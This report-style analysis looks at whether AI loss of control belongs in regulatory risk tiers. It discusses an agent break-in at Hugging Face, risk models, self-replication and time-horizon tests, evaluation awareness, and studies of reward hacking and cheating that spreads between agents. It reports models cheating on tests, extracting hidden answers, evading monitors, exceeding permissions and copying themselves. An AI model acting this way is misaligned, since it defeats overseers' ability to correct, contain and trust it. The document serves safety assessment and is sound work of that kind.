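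The Hugging Face break-in weakened the February judgement without overturning it. The Safety Report had described only rudimentary forms of the relevant behaviour, in laboratory settings, and the models had typically failed in basic ways or been easy to detect. By September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had concluded that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. No human directed the agents' individual steps, but people did stop them. The panel gave no probability of severe loss of control, and added that stopping these agents did not guarantee that humans would keep control of more capable ones.

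Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the incident for the evaluation organisation METR, went further. Moody quotes her as saying that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating models had shown six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She knows the evidence unusually well, but the scale is her own, and nobody can check how far along it a full takeover would be.

Surveys cover more people, but their results depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. The largest is a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or of an equally lasting and drastic loss of human power. The 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some gave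 very high estimates.

The same work reports that organisers put a version of that question to the audience of a public event at Harvard, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the wording and answer format also differed. Quoting such a figure without describing the sample could make the risk look several times larger or smaller.

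Grace and colleagues framed their questions in several ways, which probably explains some of the conflicting figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses the lower figure, rounded to 38%, and states that the question assumed AI that outperforms humans at every task. It also claims a "broad consensus" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat. That claim is hard to reconcile with a survey in which 62% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, although someone who put the chance at 5% could still consider the threat significant.

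Individual estimates vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects figures from effectively zero to 99.9%, including 20% from Bengio and 10–25% from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. It warns that many experts give no timeframe and that they mean different things by "doom".

None of these figures is a probability of loss of control. A question about AI causing extinction would include a pandemic that terrorists created with AI, which is misuse, and would leave out a loss of control that cost $30 billion and killed nobody. The surveys can show that concern is common among people who build AI, but they can't be used to set a threshold.

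### How likely the risk has to be

An assessor doesn't need an agreed probability to decide whether a precaution is worthwhile. Suppose that a safeguard costs a company $10 million in delay, and that it would prevent the least costly loss-of-control scenario that Stix and colleagues priced, at $30 billion. Ignoring any other benefits, the safeguard pays for itself if the probability of that event is higher than

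$10 million ÷ $30 billion = 1 in 3,000.

If the safeguard prevents the event only one time in ten, the event's probability has to be above 1 in 300 for the safeguard to be worth its cost. Many experts who consider extinction very unlikely could still find odds like these plausible for a lesser disaster. The company might not do the same calculation, because it pays the $10 million while other people would bear most of the $30 billion loss.

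The method goes wrong when the losses become enormous. Stix and colleagues put the top of their scale, human extinction, at $550 trillion. With that figure, a completely effective safeguard would be worth $10 million if it removed a 1 in 55 million chance of extinction, and nobody can estimate such risks well enough to distinguish 1 in 55 million from 1 in 55 billion. The calculation would therefore justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined threat. The case for including loss of control is more convincing when it relies on large but limited disasters.

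### Are the scenarios too speculative?

Butterick (2026), in *Big AI to humanity*, argues that predictions of AI catastrophe are too close to science fiction to help make realistic policy. Butterick, a lawyer who is suing several AI companies, gives the example of a newspaper article that imagined AI systems breaking out of their containers and designing a "supervirus". But he considers the break-out plausible and notes that it is already happening. He also thinks failed alignment is much more likely to cause a catastrophe than a malignant machine is. He therefore objects to how people imagine the disaster, and a governance tier could accommodate this objection by relying on observable failures of containment.

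The experts who consider loss of control implausible make a more serious objection. If AI could never acquire the necessary capabilities, a loss-of-control tier would be a waste of effort. This is a reason to leave the tier out, but it requires more confidence about future AI than the record of forecasting justifies. Those who rely on monitoring to prevent a disaster give a reason to require it, because somebody has to make sure that the monitoring exists and works. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

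Waiting for better evidence also has risks. GDN Online reported a warning from the UN panel that policymakers need robust evidence, but that it lags behind the technology. The EU Code appeals to the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess completely. But the Safety Report says that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Together these points support precautions that are cheap and easy to undo, such as shutdown drills and better logs, much more than a permanent ban on a type of model.

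### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of human and organisational change, more than the pace of progress in capabilities, will limit AI's effects. This develops a position that Narayanan and Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), where they compared AI with electricity and the internet. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years.

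The argument applies better to benefits than to accidents. A new drug needs a regulator's approval before it can reach patients, but an agent can break into a server without anyone's approval. A company can also start using its own model internally on the day it finishes training, without having to persuade any customers. Institutions do slow some routes to disaster, though. The identity checks, for example, stopped models from renting cloud computers and would be worth strengthening.

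Kapoor and colleagues still take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and they want a wide range of defences in which alignment is only one part and society's resilience is central. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a tier that binds a few leading companies will protect people less as other developers catch up. That is a reason not to rely on tiers alone, but it does little to weaken the case for including loss of control in them.

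### Does "rogue" language hide negligence?

After the Hugging Face break-in, many people said the agents had "gone rogue". Moody calls this an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues, although he later admits that it is hard to find other words for some of what the agents did. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a fuller case in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the system did exactly what its makers built it to do, and that harmful shortcuts are the logical result when a company gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and enforces few rules. They object to the UN panel treating agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives, and argue that talk of startling machine behaviour shifts blame from the company and advertises its product.

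They are right that the language can mislead, since few readers of a headline about a rogue agent will ask who configured the network. But the UN panel itself named neglected cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. People can also lose control through their own negligence, as a driver does when he skids on tyres he should have replaced. The definitions in use describe what people can no longer do, so an assessor can apply them without attributing any motive to the model.

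Tucker and colleagues would rely on corporate liability, which they say is already sufficient grounds for action and avoids contested claims about catastrophe. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm without anyone having to predict exactly how it would happen. But it is less suited to the worst cases, because a court can order compensation only after the harm, and the loss may be far larger than the company can pay. The panel also cited the size of losses as a difficulty, along with proving causation.

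This objection should change how regulators write the rules. A tier based only on a model's test results would be too lenient on a company with careless security. The EU Code already lists poor infrastructure security and the level of human oversight among the sources of systemic risk, so an assessor can examine the company's conduct as well as the model's. The suspicion that companies promote the risk to win rules that suit them is also a reason to watch who drafts the rules.

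### Does it crowd out present harms?

Regulators have limited staff. If an office with 20 evaluators assigns 15 of them to loss of control, only five are left for discrimination, fraud and sexual images made without the subject's consent, all of which have identifiable victims now.

The EU Code gives this complaint some support. It includes discrimination, privacy and non-consensual intimate images among the examples that companies must consider when they look for systemic risks. But a company could decide that discrimination is not systemic, whereas it can't drop loss of control. Other laws may cover the present harms better, and some measures, such as keeping good logs and reporting incidents, help with both present harms and loss of control. Where the two compete for the same staff, more work on one means less on the other. A regulator could reasonably limit how much of its budget goes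 to loss of control, or make assessment of some present harms compulsory as well, without taking loss of control off the list.

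## Mapping the ways control could be lost

Evaluators cannot test a model for "loss of control" directly, so a company that takes the risk seriously has to start by breaking it down into scenarios made of steps that someone could check. For example, an evaluator can test whether an agent keeps to a spending limit, or time how long staff take to notice that it hasn't.

There is no standard way to map how control could be lost. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the EU Code asks companies to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't define the term, and that experts disagree on which methods qualify. People who model cyberattacks can start from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the steps attackers take. No comparable catalogue exists for loss of control, so groups have used different starting points.

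### Chains from cause to harm

The most natural method is to write a story that runs from a cause to a harm and cut it into steps. The software firm whose agent copied itself to rented servers might end up with this:

| Step | What would make it possible | What should stop it | What the firm could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts copying itself against instructions | Misalignment or another malfunction | Training | Whether it keeps to instructions when breaking them would help with its task |
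| It obtains servers that nobody approved | A payment card with loose limits | Limits on spending and accounts | Whether the limits hold |
| Nobody notices in time | Staff read the logs days later | Monitoring | How long staff take to find a planted violation |
| The firm can't stop every copy | Copies on machines it doesn't administer | Agreements with hosting companies | A shutdown drill |

Stix and colleagues argue that such a chain always starts with a malfunction, either misalignment or what they call a "pure malfunction", where the system simply stops working as intended. For example, when users asked some older GPT models about a very rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead.

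A malfunction like that is harmless in a chatbot but dangerous in what Stix and colleagues call a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could acquire, enough capability and access that a malfunction alone is enough to cause loss of control. People could create this state by granting access for commercial or military advantage, or an advanced system could get around its limits. Stix and colleagues expect one or the other to happen eventually. They think loss of control is very hard to avoid after that, because even a perfectly aligned system will probably malfunction at some point during use.

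The argument requires a particular kind of malfunction, since a model could give absurd definitions for years without resisting attempts to switch it off. Stix and colleagues also decline to estimate any probabilities, so "eventually" could mean five years or five hundred. The state of vulnerability is still a useful idea for an assessor, because much of it depends on what people have connected a model to, which she can check before anything goes wrong.

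Their practical proposal is a review of exactly this. They chose it because researchers don't agree on which capabilities a model would need to cause loss of control, or at what level. (They disagree even on whether it would need to be able to copy itself.) The review has three parts:

- **Deployment context** is the combination of a task and a setting. A military office that uses a model to transcribe old documents runs a much smaller risk than one that uses it for targeting. The reviewer asks whether a malfunction would be severe, and whether it could spread to connected systems before anyone had time to respond.
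- **Affordances** come next. The reviewer asks whether the task needs each one, and lists everything the agent could do with it, including things nobody intends.
- **Permissions** limit what the agent may do with the affordances that remain. An agent may need to read a social media site, for instance, without needing to post on it. The reviewer grants the minimum and considers how much human oversight each permission removes.

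In the software firm's case, reviewers would probably have let the agent keep the payment card, since its job was to rent computers. But they would have asked why it could open new accounts without a person's approval.

The review needs only a description of the agent's job and a list of its tools, and it produces a list of access to remove. But access also makes an agent useful, so commercial pressure will work against removing it. Stix and colleagues add that a more advanced system might persuade people to grant it more access, or get around the restrictions.

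Scenario chains have a different weakness: they cover only what somebody thought of. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model built from a partial set of scenarios may give only a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound is good enough for comparing two safeguards, but it can't show that a system is safe.

### Starting from the failed control

Meta starts in the middle of the chain, with two failures of oversight that it uses to track loss of control. It tracks these instead of a list of catastrophes partly because many of the final harms may be impossible to foresee. Meta describes two scenarios for each failure.

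A company could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment because new capabilities emerge faster than it can test them, or because test results consistently fail to predict behaviour in use. It could lose the ability to monitor a deployed model because the model disables or corrupts the monitors, or adapts its behaviour to evade them. Meta separates sabotage from evasion because they call for different safeguards. Sabotage takes technical skill, whereas evasion only takes output that looks compliant. Only the first scenario, in which capabilities emerge faster than the company can test them, does not require a model to misbehave.

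This approach produces scenarios that translate directly into tests. For example, to see whether a model could evade monitoring, Meta gives it a main task and a conflicting side task and measures whether it can do both. A harder version adds a monitor that the model has to get past.

Meta's framework includes a risk only if Meta can simulate at least one scenario for it. It therefore leaves out two further failures, losing the ability to contain a model and losing the human capacity to oversee it. Meta lists these as "emerging" outcomes because it considers the methods for assessing them too immature. The rented servers are a failure of containment, and the benefits office that can no longer work without its AI system is a failure of oversight capacity. Meta's current tests could reveal whether an agent can evade a monitor, but not whether it could support itself afterwards or whether anyone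 could regain control of it. Leaving these failures out is understandable, but a low result on the two that Meta measures shouldn't reassure anyone about the other two.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers in industries such as aviation have long known that an accident can happen even when every component works. STAMP, a theory of accidents associated with Nancy Leveson, explains this by treating safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as an operator, sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. She chooses those commands using her mental picture of what the process is doing, so a wrong picture can lead to wrong commands. An accident happens when this loop fails to keep the system within safe limits.

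The matching procedure is called STPA. As *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* describes it, the analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. She then draws the control structure, works out how each command could be unsafe, and traces the reasons why that might happen. A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the software firm's command to cancel the agent's payment card, they would be:

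- The firm never cancels the card.
- It cancels the card when there was no need, and breaks a project that was going well.
- It cancels the card too late, when the copies are already earning their own money.
- It cancels the card but restores it before finding every copy.

The late cancellation is the most instructive case because control was lost even though the card company and the firm's accounts department both did their jobs.

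Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA to a hypothetical but typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally. One unsafe command they found was a shutdown that arrives after the agent has done the damage. This could happen because the alert was stuck in a queue, or because the safety team spotted the problem but had to wait for approval. Evaluating the model wouldn't reveal either delay.

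They also used two related methods. In the first, they treated companies' published safety policies as the design of a control system and looked for missing parts. They found a named role with the authority to widen a deployment but none with the authority to narrow it, though companies may well have such a person and not have published the fact. In the second, they examined how ordinary variation in people's work could add up to a failure. The most worrying finding from this second method was that safeguards can weaken together. Over several months, exceptions to the rules accumulate, staff remove alerts that have never caught anything, and reviewers have more code to check in the same hours. Each change is reasonable, but all of them come from the same pressure for speed, so a problem that gets past one safeguard becomes more likely to get past the rest.

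STPA also handles the benefits office case better than the other methods do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* includes among its causes a controller who knows she should shut a system down but won't, because her organisation depends on it. The director's off switch works, so an inspector who tested only the switch would miss this problem.

STPA gives no probabilities, and another analyst could draw the control structure differently and get a different list of hazards. The method for studying ordinary variation assumes that everyone is doing their best, which is false if an agent is adapting its behaviour to avoid detection. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization* covers only a simple loop, without interactions among several agents, so it does not yet cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The paper also leaves open whether the approach would work for AI far more capable than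 people.

### Multiplying the steps

A company deciding between tiers will eventually want a numerical estimate of the risk. The traditional way to get one is a fault tree. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines this as a method that starts from an unwanted "top event" and traces it back to its root causes. An event tree works forwards from one initiating event to its possible outcomes. A "minimal cut set" is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the top event. The four steps in the rented-servers table form one, because stopping any of them breaks that chain. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of these trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure.

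Carlucci and colleagues think every stage of this process fails for loss of control. There is no agreed list of steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of what models tend to do are too immature to supply the probabilities. Jackson and colleagues add that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, which is "rarely justified" because an AI model that is good at one step of a scenario tends to be good at the others.

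Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the software firm's experts consider each of the four steps separately and give each a probability of 10%. If the steps are independent, the probability of the whole chain is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that the agent is much more capable than its tests showed. If it is, each step has a probability of 55%. If it isn't, each has a probability of 5%. The overall probability of each step is still 10%, because 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%, so the experts would give the same four answers as before. But the probability of the whole chain is now

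0.1 × 0.55⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0092, or about 1 in 109.

That is 92 times higher, although the experts' estimates for the individual steps haven't changed. The probability is higher because each step that happens is evidence about the next. Once the agent has managed the first step, it is more likely to be the capable kind, so the probability of the second rises from 10% to 33%. The probability of the third is then 52%, and of the fourth 55%. Multiplying 10%, 33%, 52% and 55% would give the right answer, but experts who consider each step on its own don't supply the last three figures. Four separate estimates of 10% are compatible with any probability for the whole chain from zero to 10%.

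The difference could change a decision. The $10 million safeguard in the earlier cost calculation was worth buying if it would prevent an event more likely than 1 in 3,000. The firm would reject it under the independent estimate of 1 in 10,000, but it would be well worth buying under the correlated estimate of 1 in 109. Correlation also weakens the case for adding similar safeguards. A fifth barrier that fails 10% of the time would cut the independent estimate by 90%, but it would cut the correlated estimate by only 45% if it shared the same weakness.

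Modelling the correlations explicitly is possible but laborious. Ten inputs have 45 pairs, as Jackson and colleagues note, and somebody would have to guess the correlation for each. They report scepticism at their workshop that detailed models are worthwhile when the data are this poor, since the extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy.

### Where "1 in 8" comes from

A preprint posted in June 2026 nevertheless used a fault tree to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It has six threats, including AI that improves itself, AI that hides its goals, and malicious misuse. Each has a probability of between 10% and 20%, and two or three barriers stand in its way. The barriers are weak, with failure rates of 40% to 65%. For hidden goals, the central values give

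0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Adding up the six threats gives about 12.4%. The preprint then uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from a range around each central value. The median result was 12.8%, and 90% of the results fell between 11.3% and 14.4%.

That interval is narrow, despite wide disagreement among experts, mainly because the simulation draws each input independently, so a high draw for one tends to cancel out a low draw for another. Errors won't cancel this way if the experts behind the inputs share a mistaken assumption. In the preprint, moving just the six threat probabilities up or down together produces results from 8.2% to 17.9%. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives about 4%, and setting them all to the high end gives about 30%.

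The ranges are also poorly supported. The 60% failure rate for keeping an AI system in a sealed environment is based partly on informal role-playing games in which the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI and often persuaded a human "guard" to let him out. According to the preprint's notes, many other inputs are inferred values that don't appear in the cited sources. Several of the sources also supply the expert estimates with which the preprint compares its result, so their agreement is unsurprising. The narrow interval shows only that the chosen inputs are consistent with one another, so they could still be wrong.

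About a fifth of the 12.8% comes from people misusing AI that is aligned with them, in which case somebody is still in control. The preprint also reports an expected severity of only 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and presents this as a sign that damage-limiting measures would mostly work. But its formula has already multiplied the severity by the 12.8% probability of losing control. Without that step the figure is about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum because the formula adds up the scores of six consequences.

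Risk models can be useful even when their totals are wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that two models with very different totals might still rank the same safeguard first, and that this ranking may matter more for decisions than the totals. But the ranking depends on how the tree is drawn. In the preprint, better shutdown mechanisms barely change the risk because the tree places them in the path of only one of six threats, though a working off switch ought to help against several.

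Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because estimates based on public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". That seems the better choice for a tier decision today. Companies could start to supply the missing data from things they can already measure, such as the time between an alert and somebody acting on it, or the number of exceptions to their own access rules.

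## Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

Testing the AI model itself can supply some of the numbers that risk models lack. For the agent that copied itself to rented servers, a capability test could show whether it can set up a server unaided, and a propensity test could show whether it does so against instructions. In both kinds of test, evidence of danger is more reliable than evidence of safety, because weak elicitation or evaluation awareness can make a model look safer than it is.

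### How long a task an agent can complete

An AI would probably have to complete many steps and correct its mistakes to escape control, so evaluators want to know how long a task an agent can finish alone. The usual measure is the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, proposed it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

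METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes an average of their successful times. It then gives an agent six attempts at each task. Software scores the attempts, and people check any that look like cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. In simplified form, the curve is

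probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that an agent has a horizon of four hours and that b is 1. It would complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 25% of twelve-hour tasks.

The four hours in a four-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the agent can replace an experienced employee for half a day.

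Fifty per cent is also an awkward success rate for judging loss of control. An agent trying to escape a sealed environment might have dozens of attempts and need only one success. On the curve above, it would succeed at a 76-hour task one time in twenty, if the curve holds for tasks that long. But an agent trying to stay hidden for months would need to be almost perfectly reliable, because one mistake could expose it. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and the result would depend heavily on how METR analysed them.

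The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear criteria for success. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. An agent would need all three to escape people who were trying to stop it, so a long time horizon on software tasks probably overstates how close a model is to being able to escape.

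The current task set has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models of 2026 reliably. METR (2026) introduced the set in January with 228 tasks, only 31 of which take people eight hours or more, and warns that any result above 16 hours is unreliable. Small choices in the analysis also affect the results more when a model passes nearly every task. METR (2026) found that correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

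Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer to one task, and used its intermediate submissions on another to uncover the hidden tests. Its horizon depends almost entirely on how evaluators count such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
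|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still judged from the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared that the model could not fully automate AI research. The problem also affects other models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR rejected at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours.

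In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. An assessor can therefore use a time horizon to show that a model can do long tasks, but no longer to show that a leading model is too weak for a stricter tier.

A model's time horizon without chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers, may be more useful for judging safeguards. If a model has to write out its reasoning for longer tasks, a monitor can read it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's no-CoT horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, but the estimate is rough and the figure appears to be growing faster than before.

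### How much AI speeds up AI research

Automated AI research could raise the risk of loss of control in two ways. Capabilities could grow faster than a company can test them. Agents would also be writing the code and running the experiments that produce the next model, so a misaligned agent could affect that model as well as its own task.

No single test measures how much AI helps staff with their work, so evaluators combine several kinds of evidence. The easiest to collect is staff's own estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI tools made them three times as fast and raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 (all medians). METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. METR (2026) also judged that a staff survey cited in Anthropic's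 February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

A better approach is to measure how quickly a company's models improve. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and tracked an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

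METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, rather than about 2 times. But nobody outside the company can check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny also reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

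A doubled pace leaves less time to prepare for a loss of control. Safeguards that a company planned to finish in two years would be needed in one. The uncertainty also makes it difficult to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

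### Self-replication

The test most directly connected to shutdown is whether a model can copy itself and keep the copies running. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025, divides this into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out of the company, installing them on new machines, and continuing to run there for a long time. It has 86 tasks in 20 families. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. When only the hardest versions of the tasks were counted, it did so in nine families.

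Allowing ten attempts makes the scoring generous. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time has about even odds of succeeding at least once. This scoring makes sense for tasks an agent could retry quietly, such as guessing a badly protected password, but less sense for an identity check, where nine failures might alert somebody.

Passing 15 of 20 task families also doesn't mean that a model is three-quarters of the way to replicating itself, because failing one necessary step can stop the whole process. In 2025, the models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. But a human accomplice who handled those two steps could have made up for much of what the models lacked.

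RepliBench's scores are now out of date, but more recent evidence suggests a similar pattern at a higher level of capability. METR's *Progress Report* concluded that agents inside AI companies in early 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission, but could not have protected it against a high-priority effort to shut it down. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests that place agents in escape scenarios and check for runaway use of resources and behaviour aimed at survival. These tests also measure propensity, which RepliBench did not.

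### Evaluation awareness

To measure evaluation awareness, researchers mix records of tests with records of ordinary use and ask a model to tell them apart. Needham and colleagues did this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. These figures are old, and the method doesn't show whether a model would recognize a test without being asked.

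Reading a model's reasoning is a more natural way to measure whether it recognises a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment and showed "substantial situational awareness". But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

Evaluation awareness is worrying in itself, because an agent that can tell when people are watching has part of what it needs to evade them. It also makes every other test in this section less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that behaviour that undermines control is already a major challenge to safety testing in practice. It calls for tests that still work when the model knows it is being tested.

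The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, for example by building them from records of real work. But the most realistic test would connect an agent to real systems, which is risky because agents have broken into other companies' systems during tests.

### Tests of behaviour

In a typical propensity test, evaluators give an agent a goal and a chance to reach it by doing something forbidden, then count how often it takes that chance. Most recent figures are about cheating, which researchers call reward hacking when the agent exploits a flaw in how its work is scored.

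UK AISI, which built RepliBench, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests. It counted any action that was outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly prohibited, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. An AI monitor read the full record of each attempt. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated, and that they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time when asked afterwards. The Decoder adds that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then took it anyway.

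Such counts are usually too low. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. NIST, the American standards agency, gives the same warning about the cases of successful cheating that it reported from past evaluations. It had people confirm every reported case, which removes false positives but doesn't find cases that the monitor missed.

In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares models across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a company's choice of model clearly matters. The exact percentages are less important because they depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose and what it counted as cheating.

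The low score for GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to interpret than the high one for Gemini. Less than six months earlier, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, than by any other public model it had run with the same software. The tests differ, so the two results can't show how much OpenAI's models have changed. Better training could explain the low score. But METR warned in June that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour might make it more worried, because models could have learned to evade detection. A rate of 0.8% is therefore reassuring only if other evidence makes evasion unlikely.

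### Cheating that spreads between agents

These tests mostly examine single agents, but companies increasingly run agents in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating passes between agents.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. Agents were told not to write code for particular test cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. A cheating agent made the faulty test pass anyway.

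When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed their teammates' code and labelled it "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Labeling a cheat as accepted made a large difference. In one experiment, adding a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to have learned from the file both that cheating was tolerated and how to do it, and a rejection corrects only the first. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before the cheat was marked as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat in the file had no label, compared with 82% when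 it already had one.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round to 30% three rounds later.

Some of the results are less alarming than the headline figures. A third of agents in the first team experiment cheated before they had seen anyone else do it, which Vaid describes as spontaneous. But a follow-up traced this to one sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without it, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty file cheated. Cheating also carried over unevenly to a second problem. In one experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. The difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over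 with only the first one's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

The study has other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and about four-fifths of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The study is still a good reason not to treat propensity as a fixed property of a model. A company that measures a 7% cheating rate for an agent working alone can't assume the rate will be similar for a team of agents that share files.

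### Why cheating is indirect evidence

An agent that fakes a test result is trying to get its work accepted. Loss of control requires an agent to keep acting when people try to stop it, and a cheating rate doesn't measure that. METR's *Progress Report* found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish, or to look as if they had. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

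Cheating can also depend as much on the instructions as on the model. METR notes that a task's exact wording affects how often models cheat, and Vaid's single sentence about acceptance is a striking example.

The evidence is still relevant, because an agent that treats a rule as an obstacle to finishing its task might treat a spending limit or a monitor the same way, even if it doesn't seek power. An assessor who wants to know whether an agent accepts correction should test that directly, by telling it to stop when it has nearly finished or revoking a password it still needs, and then recording what it does.

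### Audits and real use

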